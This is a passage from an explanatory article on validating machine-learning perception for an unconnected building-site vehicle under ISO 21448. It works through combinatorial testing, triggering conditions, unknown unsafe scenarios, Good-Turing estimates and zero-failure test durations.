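| Given too late | The vehicle leaves a dark shed and faces the sun | Performance: the camera takes a second to adjust its exposure |
| Ended too soon | A person in front of the stopped vehicle bends down to tie a shoelace | Specification: the vehicle may restart as soon as the network reports nobody |
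| Given without need | A jacket hangs on a post beside the route | Performance: the network mistakes empty clothing for a person |

At 2 m/s, the one-second exposure delay adds 2 m to the stopping distance. The manufacturer could compensate with a faster camera or a lower speed limit at shed doors.

The shoelace case would be easy to overlook in a conventional test of the network, where it would be one missed person among thousands of still photographs, indistinguishable from misses that do little harm. Analysts using STPA can find the danger because they examine what the vehicle does next. A few lines of ordinary code outside the network could address it by requiring the driver to confirm before the vehicle restarts. The manufacturer can add this code before release without improving the detector, but only if one of the analysts thinks of the case where someone bends down.

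### Sixty million combinations

The network may detect the man behind the pipes in good light but miss him in rain. To test such combinations, the manufacturer could list ten factors: posture, clothing, concealment, distance, lighting, weather, background, slope, dirt on the lens and whatever the person is carrying. If each factor has six values, there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 combinations, and testing them all at one a minute would take about 115 years.

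*Combinatorial testing* assumes that most failures depend on only a few factors. Ten factors with six values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of values, so there are 1,620 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one per pair. Covering them all takes at least 36 tests, because each test covers only one of the 36 combinations for any given pair. It takes at most 81 tests, because a standard design called an orthogonal array covers every combination for ten factors with nine values each in 9² = 81 tests, and testers can replace each factor's three surplus values with any of the other six.

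A test suite that covers every pair can still miss a failure that needs three factors together, such as a crouching posture, dark clothing and a low sun behind the person. Ten factors form 120 groups of three, each with 216 combinations of values, or 25,920 combinations in all. Each test covers 120 of these, so the 81 tests cover at most 9,720, or 37.5%, and could miss most three-factor failures. Covering every group of three takes at least 216 tests, and the corresponding orthogonal array does it in 729, which is still manageable. Each further factor in the combination raises the minimum sixfold.

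All these counts depend on the table of factors. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), which covers 51 papers, lists dependence on expert knowledge among the difficulties of a combinatorial method for generating driving scenarios. If nobody includes reflective clothing as a value in the table, no combination will cover it.

A learned model needs more than one test per combination. In conventional software, one test is often enough because the program treats all inputs with those values alike. A neural network receives pixels, and it may respond differently to the many photographs that fit the description "crouching, dark clothing, rain". A network that misses 1 in 20 of them has a 95% chance of passing a test with a single photograph. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 independent photographs, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. With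 59 photographs for each, the 81 tests become 4,779.

### Measuring models condition by condition

Two experiments from 2026 show how hard it is to collect enough evidence even for a single condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, October 2026) tests whether a safety setting chosen under one condition still works under another. Its detectors find cars in lidar data, and each consists of four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. A detection counts as uncertain if the networks disagree about the car's position or if their confidence that it exists is low, and the system rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

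Patel and Jung chose thresholds for accepting detections so that the share of accepted detections that were wrong in each frame stayed, on average, below a limit. They set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance and added exploratory limits of 5% and 10%. They then applied each threshold unchanged to another condition, moving between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector.

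When every frame counted as independent evidence, 168 of 240 outcomes were decisive, meaning that the data showed whether the limit was met or exceeded. At the 10% limit, thresholds for at least one of the two uncertainty measures failed after transfer to far cars and to rain in at least four of five random splits of the data. In one transfer to rain, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%.

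AUROC, a common measure of how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections, did not reveal this. On its scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and in that transfer it rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. The uncertainty scores were as good as before, but 42% of all detections were wrong in rain, compared with 33% in clear weather, and the errors were spread differently over the frames.

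Some thresholds still met the 1% limit after a transfer, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. That would be a poor trade-off for the site vehicle, where a rejected detection could be a person in its path. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects.

Successive frames of a recording show the same cars on the same road, so they are not independent. When each recording was counted as one unit, most of the decisive results disappeared. Only 5 of the 240 outcomes were still decisive, and none showed a limit exceeded, because there were too few recordings. If a share α of units contains an error, n independent units will all be error-free with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. At a limit of 1%, selecting a threshold therefore takes at least 299 error-free units, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 5%. Testing that threshold at the stricter 2.5% level takes at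 least 368. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 recorded scenes, 24 of which show rain in daylight. The rainy scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so the study does not establish that rain caused these detectors to fail, but it is a good argument for testing each condition separately.

In *When and How Severely* (June 2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj examined Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter driving model that turns camera images into a planned path and a short written explanation. They altered each of 1,996 real driving clips in eight ways, using darkening, brightening, two densities of fog and four levels of random pixel noise, which produced 15,968 altered clips. For each kind of driving situation, they looked for the highest noise level at which the average path error stayed within 15% of its normal value.

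Over all clips, the highest noise level at which the average error stayed within the permitted limit was 50, on a scale tested up to 70. Four of the six situations with at least 30 clips, including intersections and stop signals, stayed within the limit even at 70, but lane keeping and following another vehicle did so only up to 50. These differences are uncertain. For the clips with a labelled situation, the average error at level 70 was only 5 mm over the limit (2.214 m against 2.209 m), which is why the overall result is 50 rather than 70. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj resampled the clips, the plausible range for lane keeping ran from 10 to 70.

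The results on severity are firmer. They cover the 5,443 pairs in which the alteration also changed the written explanation, sorted into six bands by how far the new path departed from the original. At stop signals, 11.8% of these cases fell into the two worst bands, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping. The model tolerated at least as much noise at stop signals as in lane keeping, but its errors there were more often large, plausibly because a wrong decision to stop or go changes the whole path. The bands measure distance rather than collisions, so they only approximate harm.

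### Conditions that nobody can name

A list of triggering conditions is useful only if someone can describe the conditions on it. Even in the road-sign example, ISO identifies the triggering condition merely as the circumstance that leads to the misidentification. An engineer could work out that circumstance from the design of a radar with a known range, but usually not from a neural network, which engineers cannot read like code. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) also note in *What's Really Different with AI?* that slight changes to the input can significantly change the outputs of such models. Because of a pattern of light and shade that has no name, the site vehicle's network might detect one crouching man and miss another who looks the same to any human observer and would have the same entry in a factor table.

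Nolte and colleagues also warn against attributing every difficulty to machine learning. Much of the uncertainty arises because developers cannot foresee every situation in an open world, and this affects hand-written software too. The person tying a shoelace is one example. The nameless pattern of light, however, is a problem specific to the learned model, and more imaginative analysts would still not find it.

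Retraining can also change which conditions cause a network to fail, so a list of triggering conditions applies to one set of parameters. A manufacturer who retrains a connected product every month has to check each time whether the previous list still applies. A list compiled for the final version of a frozen model stays correct for as long as the products exist, although it may be incomplete. To rely on such a list, the manufacturer has to finish retraining before the last round of tests and hold back photographs for that round, because images that have guided the training are no longer independent evidence.

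When the cause of a failure can't be identified, a triggering condition can still be defined by measured performance. Patel and Jung treat rain as a potential triggering condition and test whether the detector meets its target there, without explaining how rain might cause errors. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat the noise level at which the error leaves its permitted range as the triggering condition. The site vehicle's manufacturer could likewise set a lower light limit for the operational design domain without understanding why the network fails in the dark. It would photograph people in progressively dimmer light, record the miss rate, and set the limit above the light level at which too many people go undetected.

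This works well for factors that engineers can vary and measure, such as light, distance or rainfall. It works less well when a single condition covers very different cases. Suppose the manufacturer permits a miss rate of 0.2% in floodlight. The detector from the earlier example passes with its average of 0.149%, although its 5% miss rate for crouching people is 25 times the limit. Splitting the results by posture would expose this, but only because posture is already a named factor. If the failures depend on a pattern that no one has named, engineers can measure how often they occur but can't predict when.

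### A condition found after release

Suppose an accident investigation three years after release shows that the network often misses people in a new type of reflective poncho. Nolte and colleagues say that, for automated road vehicles, evidence of an underestimated risk must lead to a re-evaluation and the necessary updates. In severe cases, a good safety culture requires the ability to ground the fleet until the problem is under control.

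If the site vehicle's manufacturer has kept a copy of the network and a matching camera, its engineers can reproduce the failure in the laboratory and find out which ponchos cause it. They can also train a better network for the next product, but they cannot send it to the 10,000 vehicles already sold or switch those vehicles off.

The fleet runs for 20 million hours a year and has seven years of service left. If the ponchos cause one dangerous failure per 5 million hours, the manufacturer can expect 28 more over that time. If it could update every vehicle within three months, it would expect one.

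The remaining options are a physical recall and a warning to customers. A warning works only if it names a condition that people can recognise. A site manager can ban reflective ponchos or keep their wearers away from the vehicles, and if half the sites comply fully, the expected number falls from 28 to 14. No manager could act on a warning about a certain pattern of edges and shadows. Before release, the manufacturer can respond to a failure by retraining the network or adding a sensor, even if nobody can name the condition that triggers it. After release, knowing the condition is of little use unless the driver, the site manager or the vehicle itself can recognise it.

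When tests before release are inconclusive for some condition, Patel and Jung advise treating it as unverified and recording more data. A connected product could go on sale without approval for rain and gain it in a later update. The site vehicles will keep their release limits for ten years, so the manufacturer should exclude any unverified condition from those limits and describe it in terms that a driver can apply. Vehicles that are not allowed to work in rain would be hard to sell in many countries, and recording several hundred independent rainy shifts before release may well be cheaper than losing those sales.

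## Unknown unsafe scenarios

The manufacturer did not know that reflective ponchos were dangerous until the accident investigation. Under ISO 21448, developers should find as many such unknown dangers as they can before release and judge the risk from those they miss. That judgement matters more for an unconnected component, because any danger they miss stays in the product for its whole service life.

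### The four areas

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), which preceded the full standard, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. The building site examples are invented.

| Area | Example | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1: known, safe | A worker walks upright across the path in daylight | Keep or enlarge |
| 2: known, unsafe | A man crouches behind a stack of pipes | Shrink by improving the system or restricting its use |
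| 3: unknown, unsafe | A worker wears a new type of reflective poncho | Shrink as far as an acceptable effort allows |
| 4: unknown, safe | A plasterer crosses on stilts, and the network detects him although nobody tested this | None |

When somebody discovers a scenario in Area 3, it moves to Area 2. A redesign or a restriction on use can then move it to Area 1. ISO expects Areas 2 and 3 to shrink during development until the remaining risk is acceptable.

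Area 2 need not be empty at release. In one of ISO's examples, a car brakes automatically when its radar detects an obstacle, but manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans may return a similar echo. The developers limit how hard or how long the car brakes and test the known cases. They remove all but one, in which the car still brakes for a moving can. They accept this case because they assume that cans rarely move in front of cars. They then use a long test drive to gather statistical evidence about unknown scenarios.

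For a large fleet, "rarely" is too vague without a number. If a comparable object crossed a site vehicle's path once every 100,000 hours, most vehicles would never encounter one in their 20,000 hours of service, but the fleet would encounter 200 a year.

ISO suggests picturing each area's size as its share of all scenarios, but risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs. One unsafe scenario that occurs daily causes more failures than a thousand that each occur once a century. The goal for Area 3 also refers to effort, which sets when developers may stop searching but doesn't measure how much they have missed. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the 2022 edition requires developers to show "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria, the levels of risk that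 count as reasonable.

### Unknown to whom

Delseny and colleagues describe the known/unknown distinction in terms of the prior knowledge that "one may have" of a scenario. During development, "one" is the developer. After release, the people on site may know more than the developer does. A worker who jumped clear of a vehicle knows that it failed to stop, and the driver and site manager may know too, but the scenario stays in the manufacturer's Area 3 until one of them reports it.

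US crash reporting depends heavily on telemetry. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with limited telemetry may rely on the vehicle's owner to learn of a crash, so it may learn late or not at all, and the owner may not mention that the assistance system was on. A manufacturer with better telemetry may therefore report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

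The manufacturer of the site vehicles depends entirely on such reports. If it learns of 1 in 20 of the fleet's 200 expected dangerous failures, it will receive one report a year, and each may come from a different site and describe a different condition.

A scenario familiar to everyone can also be missing from the training data. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a 2026 article by self-driving car safety specialist Philip Koopman, defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Such people are common on building sites. The manufacturer can look for such gaps by comparing its training photographs with ordinary site life, which is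 much easier than imagining something new.

### Searching before release

ISO's 2019 text lists 12 methods for evaluating the risk from unknown scenarios. They include long test drives, fleet tests, simulation, comparison with existing systems and randomised inputs, such as camera images with altered patches. The methods differ in how far they can go beyond what the developers have imagined.

Exploratory driving does the most to reveal unknown unsafe scenarios, because nobody writes the scenarios in advance. Koopman (2018) points out in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that simulations and closed test courses exercise only what somebody has thought of. Public road tests can produce surprises, but they are expensive, potentially dangerous and best at finding the easy cases. For the site vehicles, variety would matter more than hours driven, since 10,000 hours at one site would mostly involve the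 same crew and machines.

Simulation can produce rare events faster through *importance sampling*, which generates dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality and gives each result less weight to compensate. If 1% of people crouch in real use but 50% do in the simulation, each failure involving a crouching person counts as one fiftieth of a failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) used an adaptive version of this method to estimate the probability of an accident on a simulated motorway 2 to 20 times faster than with plain random sampling. However, the method can only find rare events that the simulator has been programmed to be able to produce.

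Repeating the same tests has diminishing value. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox": debugging a system until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs that those tests can find, so the system may still fail in a slightly different scenario.

Engineers can generate scenarios automatically so that the tests keep changing. ISO 34502, a standard for automated-driving test scenarios, includes an annex on constrained random testing, which can produce combinations no engineer would have chosen. But most random scenarios are easy, and researchers have begun to use language models to look for harder ones.

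### An experiment with language models

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) reports a search of this kind that runs entirely on a laptop. The system under test was a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order in a circular room without hitting obstacles. It sensed obstacles with seven lidar beams, none pointing backwards, and had learned to navigate by trial and error in 15 million randomly generated scenarios.

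The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes scenarios as structured text that gives the position of every tile and the position, size and angle of every obstacle.
2. A second language model criticises them and the first revises them. Hodge and colleagues chose a different model for this step because the first showed confirmation bias when it judged its own work.
3. Ordinary software checks the format, and a simulator runs each scenario 50 times, because the robot's choices are partly random.
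4. If the robot succeeds in 45 or fewer runs, collides more than 24 times or reaches less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes variations on that scenario. Otherwise it writes something unlike its recent scenarios.

Hodge and colleagues compared this search with two random generators, one placing 1 to 10 obstacles and the other 5 to 10. Each of the three methods produced 512 scenarios, which gave 25,600 runs per method. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs with the first random generator and 79.6% with the second. It succeeded less often and collided more often in the language models' scenarios. Two of the three worst-scoring scenarios had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. The robot collided 89 times in one and 144 times in the other.

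Some of this advantage may come from placing more obstacles and tiles. The language models usually placed the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit despite their instructions. Raising the random generator's minimum from one obstacle to five reduced the success rate by 2.4 percentage points. Comparing the language models with a random generator that always placed 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would show how much of the advantage remains when the numbers are equal.

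The language models also covered less of the room than random placement did, and tended to put obstacles along eight compass directions. Hodge and colleagues have no absolute measure of coverage and recommend using the two approaches together. It is unclear how unknown the discovered scenarios were, since an engineer might well have thought of crowding obstacles around the start. Koopman expects generative AI to help with some unusual combinations but probably not to solve the problem.

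A search small enough to run on a laptop would still be useful to the site vehicles' manufacturer, especially before the last round of retraining. But any search for difficult scenarios is deliberately unrepresentative, so it does not show how often the vehicles will meet conditions that nobody has found. Estimating that frequency requires a log of ordinary operation.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

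If new conditions are still appearing at the end of a log, many more probably remain unseen. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, quantifies this intuition. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies it to machine learning systems before deployment.

Suppose testers log the main condition in each of ten hours and record rain four times, low sun three times, mud on the lens twice and fog once.

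1. Remove one hour at random and check whether its condition appears in the other nine.
2. Rain, low sun and mud would still be in the log. Only fog would be missing, because the log contains it exactly once.
3. The removed hour therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of showing a condition that the others lack.
4. If conditions are stable, the next hour relates to the log much as the removed hour relates to the other nine. Its chance of showing a new condition is also about 1 in 10.

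In general, if n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once:

P(next observation is of a new type) ≈ f₁ / n

This follows from the algebra. A type with probability p appears exactly once in n observations with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n leaves p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that the type is absent from n − 1 observations and then appears in the next. Summing over all types gives the probability that the next observation is of a new type. Strictly, this result is for a log of n − 1 observations rather than n, but the difference is small when n is large.

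Suppose the manufacturer logs 10,000 hours on customers' sites before release and sees 30 conditions exactly once each. The chance of meeting an unlogged condition in any given hour is then about 30 / 10,000, or 0.3%. A vehicle that runs for 2,000 hours a year would meet about six a year, and a fleet that runs for 20 million hours a year would meet about 60,000. By chance, the testers could have seen 20 or 40 such conditions instead of 30, so a plausible range for the fleet is about 40,000 to 80,000 a year.

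Most of these encounters may be safe. The network may still detect people beside a machine that the testers never saw. But if the manufacturer wants at most one dangerous failure per million hours, or 20 a year, no more than 1 in 3,000 of these encounters can end in one, even if the vehicles never fail in a logged condition. A connected fleet could lower the chance of meeting an unlogged condition by extending its log after release, but the unconnected fleet's log ends at release, so its estimate stays at 0.3%.

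The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **Stable conditions.** The logged sites must resemble the customers' sites for the next ten years. The log gives no warning of a poncho that nobody has yet invented.
- **Independent hours.** If fog lasts for three hours, the testers log it three times and it no longer counts as seen once, which makes the estimate too low. Counting separate shifts or sites would reduce this problem.
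- **One condition an hour at most.** An hour with both fog and mud on the lens does not fit the simple calculation.
- **A fixed way of sorting.** If the testers describe every hour so precisely that no two match, all 10,000 conditions are unique and the estimate is 100%. If they call everything "site work", it is zero.

Pal and colleagues show that the estimated share of use that falls into types with too few examples depends strongly on how finely the recordings are sorted. They took 1,533 five-second recordings of two people wearing motion sensors. Sorting them by activity gave 14 types, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each refinement raised the estimate, although the recordings were the same. With a still finer sorting of another set of recordings, about 95% of use fell into types with fewer than five examples. That figure probably reflects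 the chosen level of detail as much as the data.

The manufacturer should therefore set its categories before it opens the log and base them on factors that affect detection, such as light, posture and clothing. Even then, the estimate cannot cover patterns of light and shade that testers have no name for and so cannot log.

### The heavy tail

Koopman explains in a talk why finding and fixing surprises may achieve little. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if it contains so many rare events that together they make up a substantial share of the total. Koopman imagines testing a self-driving car for a billion miles in each of two worlds. In both, the car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

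| | Few types of surprise | Many types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of the same type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Types found | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every type found | very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

The developers see 1,000 surprises in both worlds, but the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next one will be of a new type differs. With 100 types, each appears about ten times, so almost none appears exactly once and the next surprise will almost certainly be of a type already seen. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their type, so the next has a 99% chance of being of a new type. The manufacturer could apply the same test to the dangerous failures it finds before release.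 If nearly all of them have different causes, fixing them one by one will hardly reduce the failure rate.

Koopman's numbers illustrate the argument but do not show which world is real, and the phrase "Heavy Tail Distribution" has a question mark after it in the talk. A real site probably has some common dangers and a long tail of rare ones. By 2026, Koopman was more definite, writing that there are too many edge cases to catch them all, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks like a road worker holding a portable one, but a car should respond to them differently.

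Koopman's figure of 1.01 million miles assumes that each fix removes only one type of surprise, but a fix may help with others too. Training on ponchos, for example, might also help with capes and loose coats. If each of the 1,000 fixes removed ten types, the distance between surprises would rise to 1.11 million miles. If each removed 50, it would double. Koopman's summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), accepts that generalising from observed data will help. However, retraining can fail to fix even the original problem. Koopman cites a US school district that tried to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses, without success.

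The online discussion *What's Hard About Long Tails?* offers a more general reply. One participant observes that large technology companies build extremely complex software by releasing it with bugs and fixing problems as they arise. Another answers that this works because such software does not need to be highly reliable. The site vehicle must be highly reliable, and its manufacturer cannot fix problems after deployment.

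*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving that the total failure rate, averaged over all scenarios weighted by how often they occur, stays below a threshold, instead of trying to cover every rare case. A heavy tail of rare cases is then acceptable if it contributes little enough to the total. The article sets out a research programme rather than a finished method, and it warns that simulations can underestimate risk when the simulated world differs from the real one. Bounding a very low failure rate directly also takes a great deal of testing.

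*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) accepts that a heavy tail of unknown hazardous scenarios may make it too expensive to find enough of them before release. It would allow deployment on a reasonable, evidence-based expectation of safety, provided that the developer then monitors near misses as well as accidents and corrects problems quickly. Koopman's 2026 article adds that robotaxi companies already rely on remote human assistants for edge cases, which works only if the car detects that it needs help.

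### When surprises stay unfixed

Neither of these last two answers is available for an unconnected component. Koopman and Wagner contrast their approach with traditional safety engineering, which assumes that the first unit sold is safe enough and will need no further changes apart from recalls. They doubt that feasible testing can support this assumption for machine learning in self-driving cars, but the site vehicles' manufacturer has to make it.

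How much the manufacturer loses by being unable to monitor or patch a component after release depends on how many types of unknown unsafe scenario there are and how often each occurs. If there are only a few types and each is fairly common, a thorough search before release will find nearly all of them, and later updates would add little.

Updates would also add little if the tail were as heavy as in Koopman's second world. With 100,000 equally rare types, hardly any of the fleet's 200 dangerous failures would share a type. Patching each type immediately after its first failure would prevent, on average, only 0.2 of the 200. Telemetry could still show that the estimated overall failure rate was wrong. If the fleet had 200 failures in its first year instead of the expected 20, a connected manufacturer could restrict or withdraw the vehicles, while an unconnected one might hear about only ten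 of the failures.

Being unable to patch does the most harm between these extremes, when a condition is too rare to appear in testing but common enough to recur across the fleet. Suppose a certain kind of clothing causes one dangerous failure per million hours. A 10,000-hour log has about a 1% chance of including such a failure, while the fleet would have 20 a year. As with the ponchos, a prompt update would prevent nearly all of these failures. A million-hour trial before release, like the one described earlier for proven-in-use credit, would have a 63% chance of revealing the problem while the manufacturer could still retrain the network.

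The manufacturer can also reduce the number of unforeseen scenarios by limiting where the vehicles work. A fenced yard with fixed lighting, where trained staff wear standard-issue clothing, has fewer than an open building site. Each restriction rules out some rare scenarios without anyone having to discover them first, but only while customers follow it.

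## Residual risk and the amount of testing needed before release

However long the manufacturer searches for unsafe scenarios, some risk will remain once all safety measures are in place. This is called *residual risk*. The manufacturer has to decide how much of it is acceptable and then show, before release, that the vehicles' risk stays below that level.

### From an accepted risk to a test result

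ISO distinguishes between an *acceptance criterion* and a *validation target*. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, where "unreasonable" depends on what society considers morally acceptable. It describes the product's effect on people and might be one accident per X kilometres, with X taken from traffic statistics. A validation target is a test result used as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met", such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours. One criterion may need several targets.

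*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses ISO's example of automatic emergency braking to show how residual risk relates to the amount of testing needed before release. The figures in the third step are invented.

1. The hazard analysis identifies braking for no reason as hazardous, because the car behind may collide.
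2. The developers choose a benchmark, here the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause.
3. They divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions. With 600 billion km and 200,000 collisions, the result is one per 3 million km. A safety factor of two makes the criterion one false braking per 6 million km.
4. They choose a test method and a statistical model, which turn the criterion into a distance that the car must drive without braking falsely.

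The benchmark is cautious in one respect, since many false brakings would not cause a collision.

Developers can comply with ISO 21448 without calculating any of this. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) found that the standard's clauses on risk evaluation, triggering conditions and validation strategy all permit a purely qualitative assessment. The standard also never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of a hazard and a triggering condition both depend on it.

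Industry has no common threshold either. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one specialist at each of nine companies that develop or test automated driving. The companies combined test results with engineering judgement to decide when to stop testing, but they still had no settled way to tell whether the evidence was comprehensive enough.

### Grounds for accepting a risk

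ISO lists four common grounds on which developers can base a criterion.

| Ground | The risk is acceptable if |
|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | reducing it further would take effort out of all proportion to the benefit |
| Positive risk balance (PRB) | the product prevents more harm than it causes |
| *Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), also called GAME | the product is, overall, at least as safe as comparable existing ones |
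| Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) | the product adds very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group |

For the site vehicles, the manufacturer would arguably have to justify leaving out the data connection under ALARP, because a connection is a feasible way to reduce risk. Under PRB, the vehicles would pass easily if drivers stayed as attentive as before, since the network would mostly add stops. They might fail if drivers began to rely on the network, and the manufacturer would have no way to detect this.

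Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?*, a German research organisation's preview of a 2025 conference talk, proposes a stricter criterion called "effectively no fleet incidents" (ENFLI). A rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour looks tiny to one driver, but across 100,000 cars that each use a function for 1,000 hours, it means 0.1 expected deaths and a nearly 10% chance of at least one. ENFLI would require a rate so low that nobody expects a critical event in the fleet during the product's life. The method gives less weight to less critical failures, for example ten times less for each ASIL below D.

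The following calculations use a criterion of one dangerous failure per million hours. This is lenient by comparison, since it allows the fleet 200 dangerous failures over its life.

### The zero-failure rule

To turn this criterion into a number of test hours, ISO's example assumes that failures follow a *Poisson distribution*. This means that they occur independently, one at a time and at a constant average rate R. The probability of exactly k failures in t hours is then:

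P(k failures) = e^(−Rt) × (Rt)^k / k!

For k = 0 this reduces to e^(−Rt). Suppose the vehicles pass only if they complete the test without a dangerous failure, and let A be the accepted rate. A system exactly at the limit passes with probability e^(−At), and anything worse passes less often. If α is the chance that the manufacturer will tolerate of passing a system that is too dangerous, it sets e^(−At) = α and solves for t:

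t = −ln(α) / A

With α = 0.05 and A = 10⁻⁶ per hour, t is 2.996 / 10⁻⁶, or about 3 million hours. One hundred test vehicles running 2,000 hours a year would need 15 years, which is longer than the service life of the product. The finished fleet of 10,000 vehicles will run 3 million hours in its first eight weeks, but nobody will record the results.

Under ENFLI the test would be impractically long. If "not expected" means a 5% chance of any dangerous failure in the fleet's 2 × 10⁸ hours, the accepted failure rate is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The failure-free test would then last 58 fleet lifetimes, or nearly six if the manufacturer applies the tenfold reduction for ASIL C.

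Even the 3-million-hour test is hard for a good system to pass:

| True rate of dangerous failures per million hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% |
| 1 (the limit) | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 74% |
| 0.017 | 95% |

A vehicle twice as safe as the criterion requires would fail the test nearly four times out of five. To have a 95% chance of passing, a vehicle would have to be 58 times as safe as the criterion requires.

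### Why a failure restarts the test

Betschinske and colleagues rule out extending a test after a failure, because an extension gives a system exactly at the limit another chance to pass. Suppose a test vehicle fails to stop for somebody after 2.5 million hours, and the manufacturer is tempted to accept the single failure and run the test for longer. A test that allows one failure from the outset takes 4.74 million hours. If the manufacturer switches to this longer test only after a failure, the overall probability that a system exactly at the limit passes rises from 5% to 7.6%. Each further extension would raise it again.

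The manufacturer will also want to repair the defect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure. After retraining, the 2.5 million hours would apply to the old network, which the manufacturer no longer intends to sell.

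Restarting weakens the guarantee too. If the manufacturer tests five successive versions and all are exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Anyone judging the successful test therefore needs to know how many attempts came before it.

### Older results on the limits of testing

Engineers have known for decades that testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

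The two NASA researchers also examined *reliability growth models*, which predict a program's failure rate from how the program improved as developers removed bugs. They fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of debugging. By the fitted trend, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

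Littlewood and Strigini found similarly diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, so later repairs remove increasingly rare ones.

They also calculated what a failure-free test tells somebody who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is:

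P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t₀ hours is therefore only one half. If the site vehicles pass the 3-million-hour test, this formula gives the fleet a 50% chance of completing its first eight weeks without a dangerous failure, and a 13% chance of completing its first year without one.

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the best-known figure for how much testing self-driving cars would need. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is the zero-failure rule again, since 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) is about 275 million. One hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

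Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would require observing (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a failure-free test for injuries takes only about 4 million miles.

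These results limit what testers can learn by watching a system run, but they don't prove that it is unsafe. Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliability" for fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, so the site vehicles' criterion of 10⁻⁶ counts as moderate. Testing to that criterion still takes 100 vehicles 15 years, so the manufacturer has good reason to look for a faster method.

### Splitting the problem into parts

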